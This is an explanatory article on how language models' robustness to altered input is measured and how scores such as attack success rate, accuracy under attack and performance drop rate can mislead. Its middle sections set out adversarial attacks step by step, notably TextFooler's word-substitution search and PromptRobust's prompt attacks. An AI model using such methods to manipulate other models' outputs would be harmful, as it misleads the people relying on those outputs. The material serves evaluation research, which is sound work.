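# Measuring language models' robustness to altered input, and separating it from accuracy

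## How robustness to altered input is measured

A language model's robustness is how well its performance holds up when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, a person who makes a typo in a question still wants the same answer. Researchers test robustness by altering the wording of questions with known answers and comparing the model's results before and after.

Robustness tests mostly use downstream tasks, which are the specific jobs people give a model after its general training, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, answering multiple-choice science questions, or solving arithmetic word problems. Each test item has a correct answer, which makes scoring easy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered items that the model answers correctly. A perturbation is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer.

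The difference between a model's accuracy on original and altered input is hard to interpret. A model that gets few original items right has few right answers to lose, so a small drop doesn't necessarily show that it is robust. "Altered input" can also mean anything from a doubled space to a sentence that an algorithm found after querying the model a thousand times.

### Noise, plausible variants and attacks

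The simplest perturbations are random noise. A program replaces, drops or swaps characters or words at random, without using information about what a person would type or how the model reacts. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies how altered input disturbs the internal components of language models, includes random substitution and shuffling of tokens among its perturbations. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model splits its input.

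Other perturbations imitate what users plausibly write, such as keyboard slips, "its" for "it's", a missing full stop, or the same question in other words. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 perturbations and provides code that applies them one at a time. It has one entry for generic character-level typos and another for realistic typos, which models the way people mistype (transposed letters, doubled keys, common misspellings). Tran complains that every research group writes its own version of these edits, so "typos" can mean different edits in different studies.

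Even harmless-looking edits of this kind can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One of Tran's examples comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Asked which option is not a form of precipitation, the model correctly picks wind, but it picks snow when "of" is changed to "off". Averaged over models and 1,172 questions, however, the effects are small: realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, stretched letters ("isss") by 1.9, and doubled spaces by 0.3.

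Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *Brittlebench*, partly because they report the most harmful edit in each group. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level edit lowered scores by 9.3 points for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 that they ran with minimal reasoning, and by 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Padding the prompt with stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 1.9 points, but lowered the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. Paraphrases had little effect on most of the models, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may not reflect robustness, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

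In an attack, by contrast, an algorithm tries many alterations on the model under test and keeps the ones that lower its performance. The resulting text may look no stranger than a plausible variant, since a swapped synonym could come from a random generator, a user or an attack. The difference is in how the synonym was chosen. Random noise is used to measure average damage, and an attack to measure how much damage someone can do deliberately. *How Perturbations Propagate* controls for this difference by comparing substitutions from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to pick harmful replacements, with random substitutions at the same positions. Because the positions are the same, any extra damage from HotFlip must come from its choice of replacements.

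These measurements assume that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues explicitly require that a perturbation neither change the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every kind of edit and human annotators check the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Tran applied a stricter test by asking a language model whether the original and edited texts mean the same thing. Word-level edits passed only 74% of the time, though the test used just six source texts, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The two results are compatible because an edit can remove a little of a sentence's meaning without changing the correct answer.

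### A word-substitution attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers. It works without access to the model's internals, using only the predicted label and confidence scores the model returns for each text the attacker submits.

1. Rank the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls. If F(X) is that score for the text X, the importance of a word w is F(X) − F(X without w). When the deletion alone already changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Words such as "the" and "when" then leave the list.
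2. Collect synonyms for the top word. TextFooler takes up to 50 near neighbours in a table of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, and candidates that push the similarity of the whole sentence, as a separate network scores it, below a threshold.
3. Try each remaining candidate on the model. If one or more of them flip the prediction, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops.
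4. If none of them does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list.

If the list runs out before the prediction flips, the attack has failed and the model keeps its point for that item.

One negative film review in the test described characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive.

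Jin and colleagues ran the attack on BERT, a 2018 model and the strongest of the classifiers they tested. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack replaced about a sixth of the words and needed an average of 166 queries per review. When they skipped step 1 and replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. So about 57 of the 74.5 points BERT lost depended on choosing which words to replace. This control is still harsher than random noise, because it picks the most damaging synonym at every position.

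*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that reimplements 16 attacks from the literature, breaking each into four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded (for TextFooler, any wrong label counts). Constraints define which changes are allowed. A transformation generates possible changes, and a search method selects among them. Changing any of the four parts creates a different test, which will generally give the same model a different score.

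### The four outcomes of a paired test

Suppose there is no search at all. A researcher fixes a set of altered items in advance and runs the model on both versions of each. Every item then has one of four outcomes. Here are invented counts for 1,000 items:

| | Right on altered version | Wrong on altered version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong on original | 50 | 150 | 200 |
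| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

The basic scores all come out of this table. Clean accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Perturbed accuracy, the share correct on the fixed set of altered items, is 770 out of 1,000, or 77%. The absolute drop is the difference, 3 percentage points. (Some researchers divide the drop by clean accuracy, which gives a performance drop rate of 3.75%.)

Of the 800 items that the model got right at first, it got 80 (10%) wrong after the perturbation. Accuracy fell by 3 points rather than 8 because 50 other items went from wrong to right. In general, if b items go from right to wrong and c items from wrong to right, the absolute drop in accuracy is (b − c) divided by the number of items. If 200 items changed in each direction, accuracy would stay the same. This is why significance tests on paired outcomes use b and c.

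A typo can repair an answer simply because the model gave two options nearly equal probability, and it can break an answer for the same reason. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words ("their" for "there") moved accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than a point on average, yet changed around fifty answers on each model. A loss of 0.85 points on 1,172 questions is a net loss of ten correct answers. If all fifty changes were between right and wrong, about thirty broken answers were partly offset by twenty repaired ones, although some of the fifty may have gone from one wrong answer to another. Either way, a reader who saw only the two accuracies would conclude that the edit had little effect.

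### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Attacking an item that the model already gets wrong is pointless, so evaluators normally just count it as wrong. This leaves the table's wrong-to-right cell empty when the alteration is an attack. Two scores are common. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct items that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all items that the model still answers correctly after the algorithm has searched for altered versions that cause errors.

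Since the only correct answers left are those that were correct at the start and survived, one score follows from the other:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, an attack that broke the same 80 of the 800 correct answers would have a success rate of 10%, and accuracy under attack would be 80% × 90% = 72%. The fixed test gave 77% because it also counted 50 wrong answers that happened to become correct when the input was altered. The attack is tried only on items the model first answered correctly, so it can't produce these gains.

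The figures that Jin and colleagues published fit the formula. Against one of their smaller classifiers, on long film reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%, and 1 − 0.3/89.8 gives the 99.7% success rate they report. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate for a range of open models. For Llama 7B on film reviews, they give a clean accuracy of 94.83% and a success rate of 13.50%, and 94.83% × (1 − 0.135) gives the 82.03% accuracy under attack that they report.

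The formula can also be used to check reported figures. For T5-11b on a news-classification task, Yang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.12%, a success rate of 15.31% and an accuracy under attack of 84.69%. By the formula, accuracy under attack should be about 78%. The reported figure is exactly 100% minus the success rate, so somebody probably left out the multiplication by clean accuracy.

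Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models in opposite orders. On a sentiment task, Yang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on 12.9% of the items OPT-1.3b had initially answered correctly and on 11.0% for the larger OPT-2.7b, which makes the larger model more robust by success rate. But OPT-1.3b had a higher clean accuracy (94.4% against 89.0%) and was still more accurate under attack (82.3% against 79.2%). Both scores are correct, because success rate measures how fragile a model's correct answers are, while accuracy under attack measures how many correct answers a user would have left.

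The absolute drop in accuracy is also biased in favor of models with lower clean accuracy. Under attack, the drop equals clean accuracy times the attack's success rate. An attack with a 10% success rate therefore lowers accuracy by 9 points for a model with 90% clean accuracy, but by only 5 points for a model with 50%. Ranking models by the size of the drop makes the second model look more robust, even though the attack succeeds equally often on both.

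### Stable answers and correct answers

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes. This definition combines stability and correctness, which are quite different properties.

Consider a model that answers B to every multiple-choice question. No typo or paraphrase will ever move it, and no attack will either. Its absolute drop is zero and its attack success rate is zero. If there are four options and the correct answers are spread evenly among them, it is right 25% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. It is perfectly stable and of no use to anyone. (Some scores correct for chance partly to deal with models like this.)

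Two measures distinguish robustness from accuracy. Output consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in every version tested. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly in every version. If B is the correct answer to a quarter of the items, a model that always answers B scores 100% on output consistency and 25% on worst-case accuracy.

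For the 1,000 items above, worst-case accuracy over the two versions is 72%, the share in the right/right cell. Output consistency counts those 720 items plus any of the 150 twice-wrong items on which the model gave the same wrong answer both times. If the task has only two possible labels, all 150 count, and consistency is 87%. With four options, consistency could be anywhere from 72% to 87%, and calculating it requires a record of the answers themselves, not just whether they were right.

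Definitions of consistency also differ between papers. Kumar and Mishra describe a consistency rate, which is the share of answer pairs that agree. If a model gives the same answer to nine of ten wordings of a question, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree and the item scores 80%. The same item scores zero under output consistency as defined here.

Worst-case performance can be measured by perturbation or by item. Romanou and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy under the single perturbation with the lowest average accuracy. This is less strict than the item-level measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. For example, suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy on 1,000 items, and two perturbations each break a different 80 items and repair none. Accuracy is 72% under either perturbation, but item-level worst-case accuracy is 64%, because 160 of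 the items the model originally answered correctly fail in at least one version. Adding versions can lower the item-level figure but never raise it, so worst-case accuracy over five wordings is not comparable with worst-case accuracy over fifty. Accuracy under attack likewise depends on the length of the search, because a longer search tries more versions and an item counts as correct only if none of them produces an error.

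### Three reasons for a change in the score

A robustness score is meant to measure how well a model handles a perturbation, but one model may also score better than another because the two differ in clean accuracy or because the test was easier for one of them.

Sometimes two models' clean accuracies are too close to explain the difference in their accuracy under attack. On film reviews, Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 91.5% for T5-3b and 92.3% for OPT-1.3b. Under attack, the accuracies were 32.6% and 75.2%. A difference of less than one point in clean accuracy cannot account for the 43-point difference under attack. Either the models really differ in robustness or the attack's search worked less well against one of them, and these accuracies alone are not enough to tell which.

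Clean accuracy can do a good deal of work elsewhere. Morris and colleagues took a small sentiment classifier and trained a second version of it on TextFooler's altered sentences, a procedure known as adversarial training. They then attacked both versions with HotFlip. From their accuracies one can work out that HotFlip's success rate fell from 16.5% to 9.9%, which looks like a clear gain in robustness. Yet accuracy under attack also fell, from 64.6% to 55.8%, because clean accuracy had gone from 77.3% to 61.9%. The retrained classifier lost a smaller fraction of its correct answers and had fewer of them at every stage. (Against TextFooler itself the training did help on both counts, with accuracy under attack rising from 2.2% to 29.6%.)

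The same experiment shows that measured robustness depends on the attack used. Morris and colleagues subjected the original classifier to five attacks, and its accuracy under attack ranged from 2.2% with TextFooler to 64.6% with HotFlip. The model and its accuracy on unaltered input were the same throughout, so either number, reported as "the robustness" of this classifier, would mostly reflect the attack.

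A higher success rate also doesn't show that an attack searches better. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) compared the two search methods under identical constraints and attributed TextFooler's advantage to looser enforcement of the rules on which substitutions are allowed. Loosening such rules can make the same model look less robust. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

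## PromptRobust and a transfer-learning study: how the choice of score changes the result

Most of the attacks described so far alter the text a model has to classify. Chat model users also write an instruction, such as "Classify this sentence as positive or negative", and may use the same one for thousands of texts. In *PromptBench*, a benchmark later renamed PromptRobust, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked only the instruction. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much a judgment of robustness can depend on the score used.

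### How PromptRobust works

Each input consists of a prompt (the instruction) and a sample (the text to work on). Jin and colleagues' TextFooler searches for a harmful wording of each sample separately. PromptRobust searches for one wording of the prompt that does the most damage on average across a dataset. Attacking each prompt took about 100 passes through the data, so Zhu and colleagues used at most 1,000 items per dataset, and only 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

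PromptRobust adapted seven attacks. TextBugger and DeepWordBug introduce typos, while TextFooler and BertAttack replace words. CheckList adds a random string of letters and digits to the end of the prompt, and StressTest adds an irrelevant phrase such as "and false is not true". The seventh, called semantic, uses prompts written in six other languages and translated into English to imitate the phrasing of non-native speakers.

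One of the original prompts began "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". DeepWordBug turned two of its words into "iestructor" and "answex". TextFooler changed "answer" to "address", which arguably asks for something else. (Five volunteers accepted at least 85% of a sample of altered prompts as equivalent to the originals.)

The benchmark covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, from film reviews and grammar to translation and mathematics. It contains 4,788 adversarial prompts. Zhu and colleagues took three prompts of each of four types and attacked them in seven ways for five models on 13 datasets. This would make 5,460 adversarial prompts, but they left out 672 because two models, Vicuna and Llama 2, gave meaningless output on some datasets.

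Accuracy doesn't suit every task in this list, since a translation is rarely just right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore wanted a score that would work across tasks, and defined the performance drop rate as:

PDR = 1 − (score with the attacked prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

For classification, the score is the number of correct answers, so PDR is the absolute drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For reading comprehension and translation, the score measures overlap with a reference answer. A PDR of 0 means the attack left the overall score unchanged, and a PDR of 1 (or 100%) means the score fell to zero. A negative PDR means the model scored higher with the altered prompt than with the original.

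Word replacement lowered performance the most, with an average PDR of 33% for BertAttack and 31% for TextFooler. The average was 22% for the semantic variants, 21% and 17% for the two typo attacks, 12% for added strings, and 11% for added phrases.

Zhu and colleagues also give a higher figure for word-level attacks, 39%, in their introduction. Averaging the two word-level attacks over only the eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks, gives the same number, so this may be its source, though the paper doesn't confirm it. If so, part of the difference comes from which models were included. Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models, are in all the GLUE averages but missing from four of the other five datasets.

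GPT-4 and Google's UL2 were the most robust models, each with an average PDR of 8%. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model trained on user-shared conversations, was the least robust, at 69%.

### Which models and prompts entered the comparison

Zhu and colleagues first ran the models on unaltered prompts and dropped those that did badly. Dolly, for example, scored 0.53% on a dataset where the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Dropping such a model is sensible because PDR divides by the score on unaltered prompts, and the result is meaningless when that score is close to zero.

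However, Vicuna stayed in with a mean clean accuracy of 21.1% on film reviews. All three of the excluded models did better there: Dolly had 47.8%, GPT-NeoX 21.5% and Cerebras-GPT 21.3%. (Vicuna was well ahead of them on the other GLUE datasets, which is presumably why it stayed.)

Guessing would give about 50% on film reviews, so a model at 21% has probably failed to return a usable label most of the time. Its PDR therefore partly measures how easily a change of wording stops it from answering in the required form. Stronger models had this problem too. In a separate test where the film reviews were also altered, GPT-4's accuracy was 63.5% with clean prompts and 0% with BertAttack's prompts, far below the roughly 50% expected if it were only confused about whether a review was positive. Zhu and colleagues mention replies such as "None of the above choices", which score zero regardless of how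 the model judged the review. They also found that prompts with three worked examples held up better than prompts without any, which fits this explanation because the examples show what a valid answer looks like.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and attacked the three that performed best. A prompt chosen this way is unusually good for the model and sample of items it was tested on, so almost any rewording is likely to do worse.

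For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose scores follow a normal distribution. The best three of ten prompts would then average about one standard deviation above the mean. Vicuna's clean accuracy on film reviews had a mean of 21.1% and a standard deviation of 15.4 points, so its best three prompts would average about 36.5%. A drop from there to the mean is a PDR of 42%, even without any search for harmful wordings. For UL2, with a mean of 95.9% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the same drop is a PDR of about 1%. Vicuna's reported PDR on film reviews was 83%, so selection could account for about half of it.

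The number is still useful. A developer who has carefully tuned a prompt may want to know what happens when somebody edits it, and a model whose accuracy varies by 15 points between ordinary prompts is hardly robust. But PromptRobust attributes the 42% to the attack, when it reflects prompt sensitivity in general.

Zhu and colleagues measured GPT-4's score using prompts that the attacks had found for ChatGPT, instead of running the attacks against GPT-4 itself. They acknowledge that GPT-4's apparent robustness may only show that these prompts transfer poorly.

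PromptRobust's transfer results provide a check on this. Prompts altered to attack ChatGPT produced an average PDR of about 2% on UL2 and 3% on T5-large, another Google model, compared with 8% and 14% for attacks aimed directly at those models. GPT-4's 8% also came from ChatGPT's prompts, so GPT-4 was the most fragile of the three on transferred prompts, even though the UL2 and T5-large tests used only the most damaging ones. This may be because prompts transfer better between two OpenAI models than from ChatGPT to a Google model. Even so, the 8% scores for GPT-4 and UL2 are not directly comparable, because GPT-4's came from transferred prompts and UL2's from a direct attack.

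### Relative drops and the problem of guessing

A good argument for dividing the drop by clean accuracy is that the same drop in points is a larger share of a less accurate model's correct answers. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the first loses 6.25% of its correct answers and the second 8.33%.

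Samsami and colleagues studied misleading hints rather than typos or synonyms. They added lines such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions where A was wrong, and compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The larger model had the smaller relative drop in every family. Smaller models also tended to have larger absolute drops, so the finding doesn't depend much on which of the two scores is used.

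Relative drops can mislead when a model's clean accuracy is low. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, tested image classifiers using the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, which is 1 minus the PDR. They point out that an untrained model giving random answers would get a perfect ratio of 1. A model that always answers B would get the same score.

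A model doesn't have to be completely random for this to distort a comparison. Suppose that a task has two equally common classes, so that guessing gives 50%, and that two models take the same test:

| | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Absolute drop | PDR | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33% | 75% |
| Model Y | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 17% | 100% |

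Under the perturbation, Y fell from 10 points above chance to chance level. X fell from 40 points above chance to 10, so it still gets some information from the text. Y nevertheless looks better by both absolute drop and PDR, because it had only 10 points to lose before reaching chance.

The last column is a chance-corrected drop:

(clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance level)

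The correction for chance matters more when there are fewer possible answers. In Samsami and colleagues' example, the relative drops of 6.25% and 8.33% become 9% and 14% if the questions have four options, and 17% and 50% if they have two. The benchmarks in *Too Big to Fool* had from 2 to 13 options per question, so equal relative drops on two of them needn't represent equal losses of ability. Laugros and colleagues used 100 image classes, so chance was about 1% and the correction would have changed little.

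The most obvious weakness of chance correction is that it divides by a small number when the model is weak. On a 200-item test, a clean accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Y's advantage over guessing could then be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, which would make its corrected drop almost impossible to estimate precisely.

PDR becomes unstable for the same reason when clean accuracy is close to zero. It has a maximum of 100% but no minimum. A model that rises from 5% to 15% has a PDR of −200%, which in an average would cancel out two cases in which a model's accuracy fell to zero. In Zhu and colleagues' transfer results, for example, Vicuna had an average PDR of −139%, with a standard deviation of 567%, on the prompts BertAttack produced for T5-large. These figures are very weak evidence about Vicuna's robustness. The most likely explanation for them is that some of its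 scores with the original prompts were tiny.

Chance can also be the wrong floor. If 70% of the items in a two-class task belong to one class, a model can score 70% by always naming that class, so 50% is too low a baseline. Scores can fall far below chance, too. A model will score 0% on Samsami and colleagues' questions if it follows every false hint or if its replies contain no valid label.

An attack that searches separately for each item changes things further. Imagine a model that picks one of two labels at random, with a fresh pick whenever the wording changes. On a fixed set of altered items it scores 50% before and after, and looks perfectly robust. But an attack can keep trying new wordings until the model gets the item wrong. After ten wordings the chance that an initially correct answer has survived is 1 in 1,024, so the attack success rate is nearly 100%. The objection that guessing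 passes for robustness therefore applies to fixed perturbations, and much less to attacks on individual items. (The model that always answers B still escapes.)

Laugros and colleagues took a simpler approach and compared ratios only between models with similar clean accuracy. This is the safest rule where it can be applied, but it can't be used to compare a weak model with a strong one, which is often the comparison people care about. Some researchers instead fit a trend across many models to see how a model does relative to others of similar clean accuracy.

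### When accuracy under attack and attack success both rise

When Morris and colleagues retrained their sentiment classifier, HotFlip's success rate and the classifier's accuracy under attack both fell. The two scores can also rise together. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack succeeds on half of its correct answers, so its accuracy under attack is 30%. If more training raises clean accuracy to 90% and the attack's success rate to 60%, accuracy under attack rises to 36%.

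Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility when they introduce their scores in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*. They wanted to know whether transfer learning, which means training a model on one task so that it does better on another, makes models easier to attack.

The transfer-learning study used ten fairly small models, from BERT and GPT-2 with a little over 100 million parameters to Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. The three tasks were detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias, each with two balanced classes. In the ordinary condition, the researchers trained a model on 600 examples of the target task. In the transfer condition, they first trained it on 12,000 examples of a different task and then on the 600. They attacked both versions with TextFooler and with A2T, which uses the model's gradients to decide which words to replace.

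Ten models and three tasks give 30 comparisons, each an average over both attacks and over different first tasks. Clean accuracy rose in 20 of them and attack success in 25. For GPT-2 on gender bias, clean accuracy went from 76.3% to 79.1%, and attack success from 39.7% to 47.8%. Turbal and colleagues describe this as a 20.4% increase in attack success, which is relative to the starting rate. In percentage points, it is 8.1. (Their text attributes the result to hate speech, but in their table it belongs to gender bias. On hate speech, GPT-2's attack success rose by less than one point and its accuracy fell slightly.)

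The conflict between the two scores turned out to be rare. Accuracy under attack and attack success both rose in just two of the 30 comparisons, and only barely. Phi-2 on gender bias went from 39.0% to 39.4% in accuracy under attack while attack success went from 51.4% to 51.9%. The other case was GPT-2-medium, also on gender bias:

| GPT-2-medium, gender bias | Without transfer | With transfer |
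|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| Attack success rate | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 40.8% | 41.0% |

Transfer learning may have made GPT-2-medium less robust, with higher clean accuracy hiding the loss, but the attack success rate could also have risen without any of the old correct answers becoming more fragile. Per 1,000 texts, the model gained 63 correct answers when there was no attack, and the attacks broke 61 more than before. We would expect about this result if the model only just got nearly all the newly correct answers right and nothing changed for the rest. The success rate would then rise because more of the correct answers were easy to break.

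So attack success rate is not completely independent of accuracy either. Dividing by the number of correct answers adjusts for how many there are, but not for which items the model got right. A model that learns to answer harder items will often do so with little confidence, and those answers are the easiest for an attack to change.

This explanation works less well for the rest of the study. Clean accuracy and attack success both rose in 18 comparisons. Accuracy under attack fell in 15 of these, stayed the same in one, and rose only in the two just described. Adding fragile correct answers can raise the attack success rate, but it can't by itself reduce the number of answers that stay correct under attack. For GPT-2 on gender bias, that number fell from 46.0% to 41.3% of all texts even though clean accuracy rose. These 15 cases are therefore stronger evidence that transfer learning did harm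 than the rise in attack success alone would suggest.

The rise in attack success is less uniform than the overall count implies. Across combinations of training sequence and attack, it occurred in every case for RoBERTa but in only 42% of cases for Phi-2. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are less affected, which is true of RoBERTa on average. But the largest relative increase in the table was for RoBERTa-large, whose attack success on political bias rose from 35.5% to 47.4%.

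Turbal and colleagues also report a case where attack success fell because the model got worse at its task. They trained BERT on hate speech, then on political bias, then on gender bias, and tested it again on hate speech, both with and without the A2T attack. Clean accuracy on hate speech had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, and attack success from 30.6% to 21.6%. Accuracy under attack was almost unchanged, at 54.3% before and 55.0% after. Judged by attack success, BERT had become much more robust, but it had also become worse at the task, and the examples it no longer classified correctly may well have been ones that an attack would have made it misclassify anyway.

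Guessing between two balanced classes gives 50% accuracy, but accuracy under attack was below 50% in 58 of the 60 conditions in the main table. For each text, the attacks searched for a wording that would produce an error, and often found one, so the low scores do not mean that the models had become worse than chance at recognising bias.

### Typos in 41 models

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) studied robustness from the point of view of someone choosing a model. Intent classification is the step in which a voice assistant identifies the kind of request it has received, for example that "Set an alarm for 7am" is a request to set an alarm. They tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. To test robustness, they altered 500 requests from MASSIVE, a dataset with 60 possible intents, in four ways without any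 search.

They discuss only the 28 models with a clean accuracy above 30%, because they consider changes in the scores of near-random models noisy and uninformative. The rule makes sense, but "near-random" describes the other 13 models loosely. Guessing uniformly among 60 intents would give 1.7%, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct missed the cut with 29.6%. A better reason to leave out weak models is that they have few correct answers to lose. One small DeepSeek model scored zero because it used up its 20-token limit on reasoning before answering. No perturbation can lower that score, so the model would look perfectly robust by absolute drop, and its PDR would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

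Converting the requests to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models. This suggests that the requests were already in lower case; if so, the result is not evidence about robustness. Removing punctuation also made almost no difference, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Typos lowered scores much more, by amounts that varied widely between models.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input with many typos because its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. The older Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest clean accuracy, lost 11.7 points. On these figures, Qwen2.5 scores 61.1% with typos and Qwen2 scores 60.1%, so the recommended model's advantage is one point on a test with 500 items and a single random set of typos.

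Ganesh and colleagues state that their drops are percentage points and not relative changes, but the figures are probably mislabelled PDRs, unless the typo test used a different number of items. With 500 items, each answer is worth 0.2 points, so a difference between two accuracies has to be a multiple of 0.2. The drops of 1.3 and 11.7 are not, and neither are the 6.9 and 25.9 reported for two other models. All four fit as relative drops. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 312 correct answers, and losing 4 of them is a drop of 1.3%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had 359, and losing 42 is a drop of 11.7%. The 6.9 and 25.9 match losses of 22 out of 321 correct answers and 67 out of 259.

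The choice between the two readings changes the ranking:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported drop with typos | Accuracy with typos if the drop is in points | Accuracy with typos if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% | 38.4% |

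If the drops are relative, Qwen2-7B-Instruct is more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both with and without typos, so there is no reason to prefer the newer model for messy input. If the drops are in percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more accurate overall only when more than about 90% of requests contain typos. Below that share, the older model's 9.4-point lead on clean requests outweighs its deficit on requests with typos.

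Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was more stable under either reading, because typos hurt its answers less by any measure of the drop. But someone choosing a model for a voice assistant mostly wants correct answers, so perturbed accuracy is the relevant score for that choice.

Stanford's 2022 HELM benchmark (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) used a worst-case score instead of a drop. For each test item, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues made several versions, with changes such as typos and altered capitalisation, and took the model's lowest score on any of them. For right-or-wrong questions this is worst-case accuracy, which depends on accuracy as well as stability. A model that is right 60% of the time and never changes an answer would score 60%. It would rank below a model that is right 90% of the time but gets a quarter of those questions wrong in at least one version, which would score 67.5%.

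## Adversarial GLUE: whether the altered examples still have the same answer

If an alteration changes the correct answer but the label stays the same, a model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this in *Adversarial GLUE* by having people check the altered items. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, contains adversarial versions of tasks from GLUE, the collection of English classification tasks that PromptRobust also uses.

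### How a synonym can change the answer

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives an example of an attack that changes the correct answer. The original text, from a film review, says the people behind the film "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler replaced three words, producing "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A BERT classifier labeled the first version positive and the second negative. This counts as a successful attack because the dataset's label for the review is still "positive". But a person who could make sense of the second version would probably call it negative too, so the classifier was arguably right both times.

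Suppose the correct answer has changed in this way for 20% of the altered items in a two-class test, but the answer key has not. A model that answered every item correctly would score 100% on the original items and 80% on the altered ones, so its score would fall 20 points even though it made no mistakes.

Less accurate models appear to lose less. If a model gives the truly correct answer to a share *a* of the altered items, and a share *f* of the labels have changed, then its measured accuracy is:

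a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

The formula includes the second term because, with two classes, a wrong answer to an item whose correct label has changed matches the old label. It assumes the model is equally accurate on items with changed and unchanged labels. If 20% of the labels have changed, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% against the old labels, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 56%. They appear to have lost 16 and 4 points, though neither has become less accurate. After correcting for chance, the drop is 40% for both models, so the correction removes the weaker model's advantage here but still shows a large loss that didn't occur.

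Adversarial attacks probably change the correct answer more often than random edits do. If a model interprets text accurately, the easiest way to flip its prediction may be to change the text's meaning. Examples whose correct answer has changed could then make up a larger share of the successful attacks on better models.

### How people read the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested how people read altered texts. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and kept alterations that fooled the classifier. Each of 378 participants labeled five altered and five unaltered texts, in mixed order, as positive or negative. No text was longer than 50 words.

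Participants gave the altered texts their original label 71.9% of the time. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class. However, participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so only 17 of the 28 percentage points can be due to the attacks.

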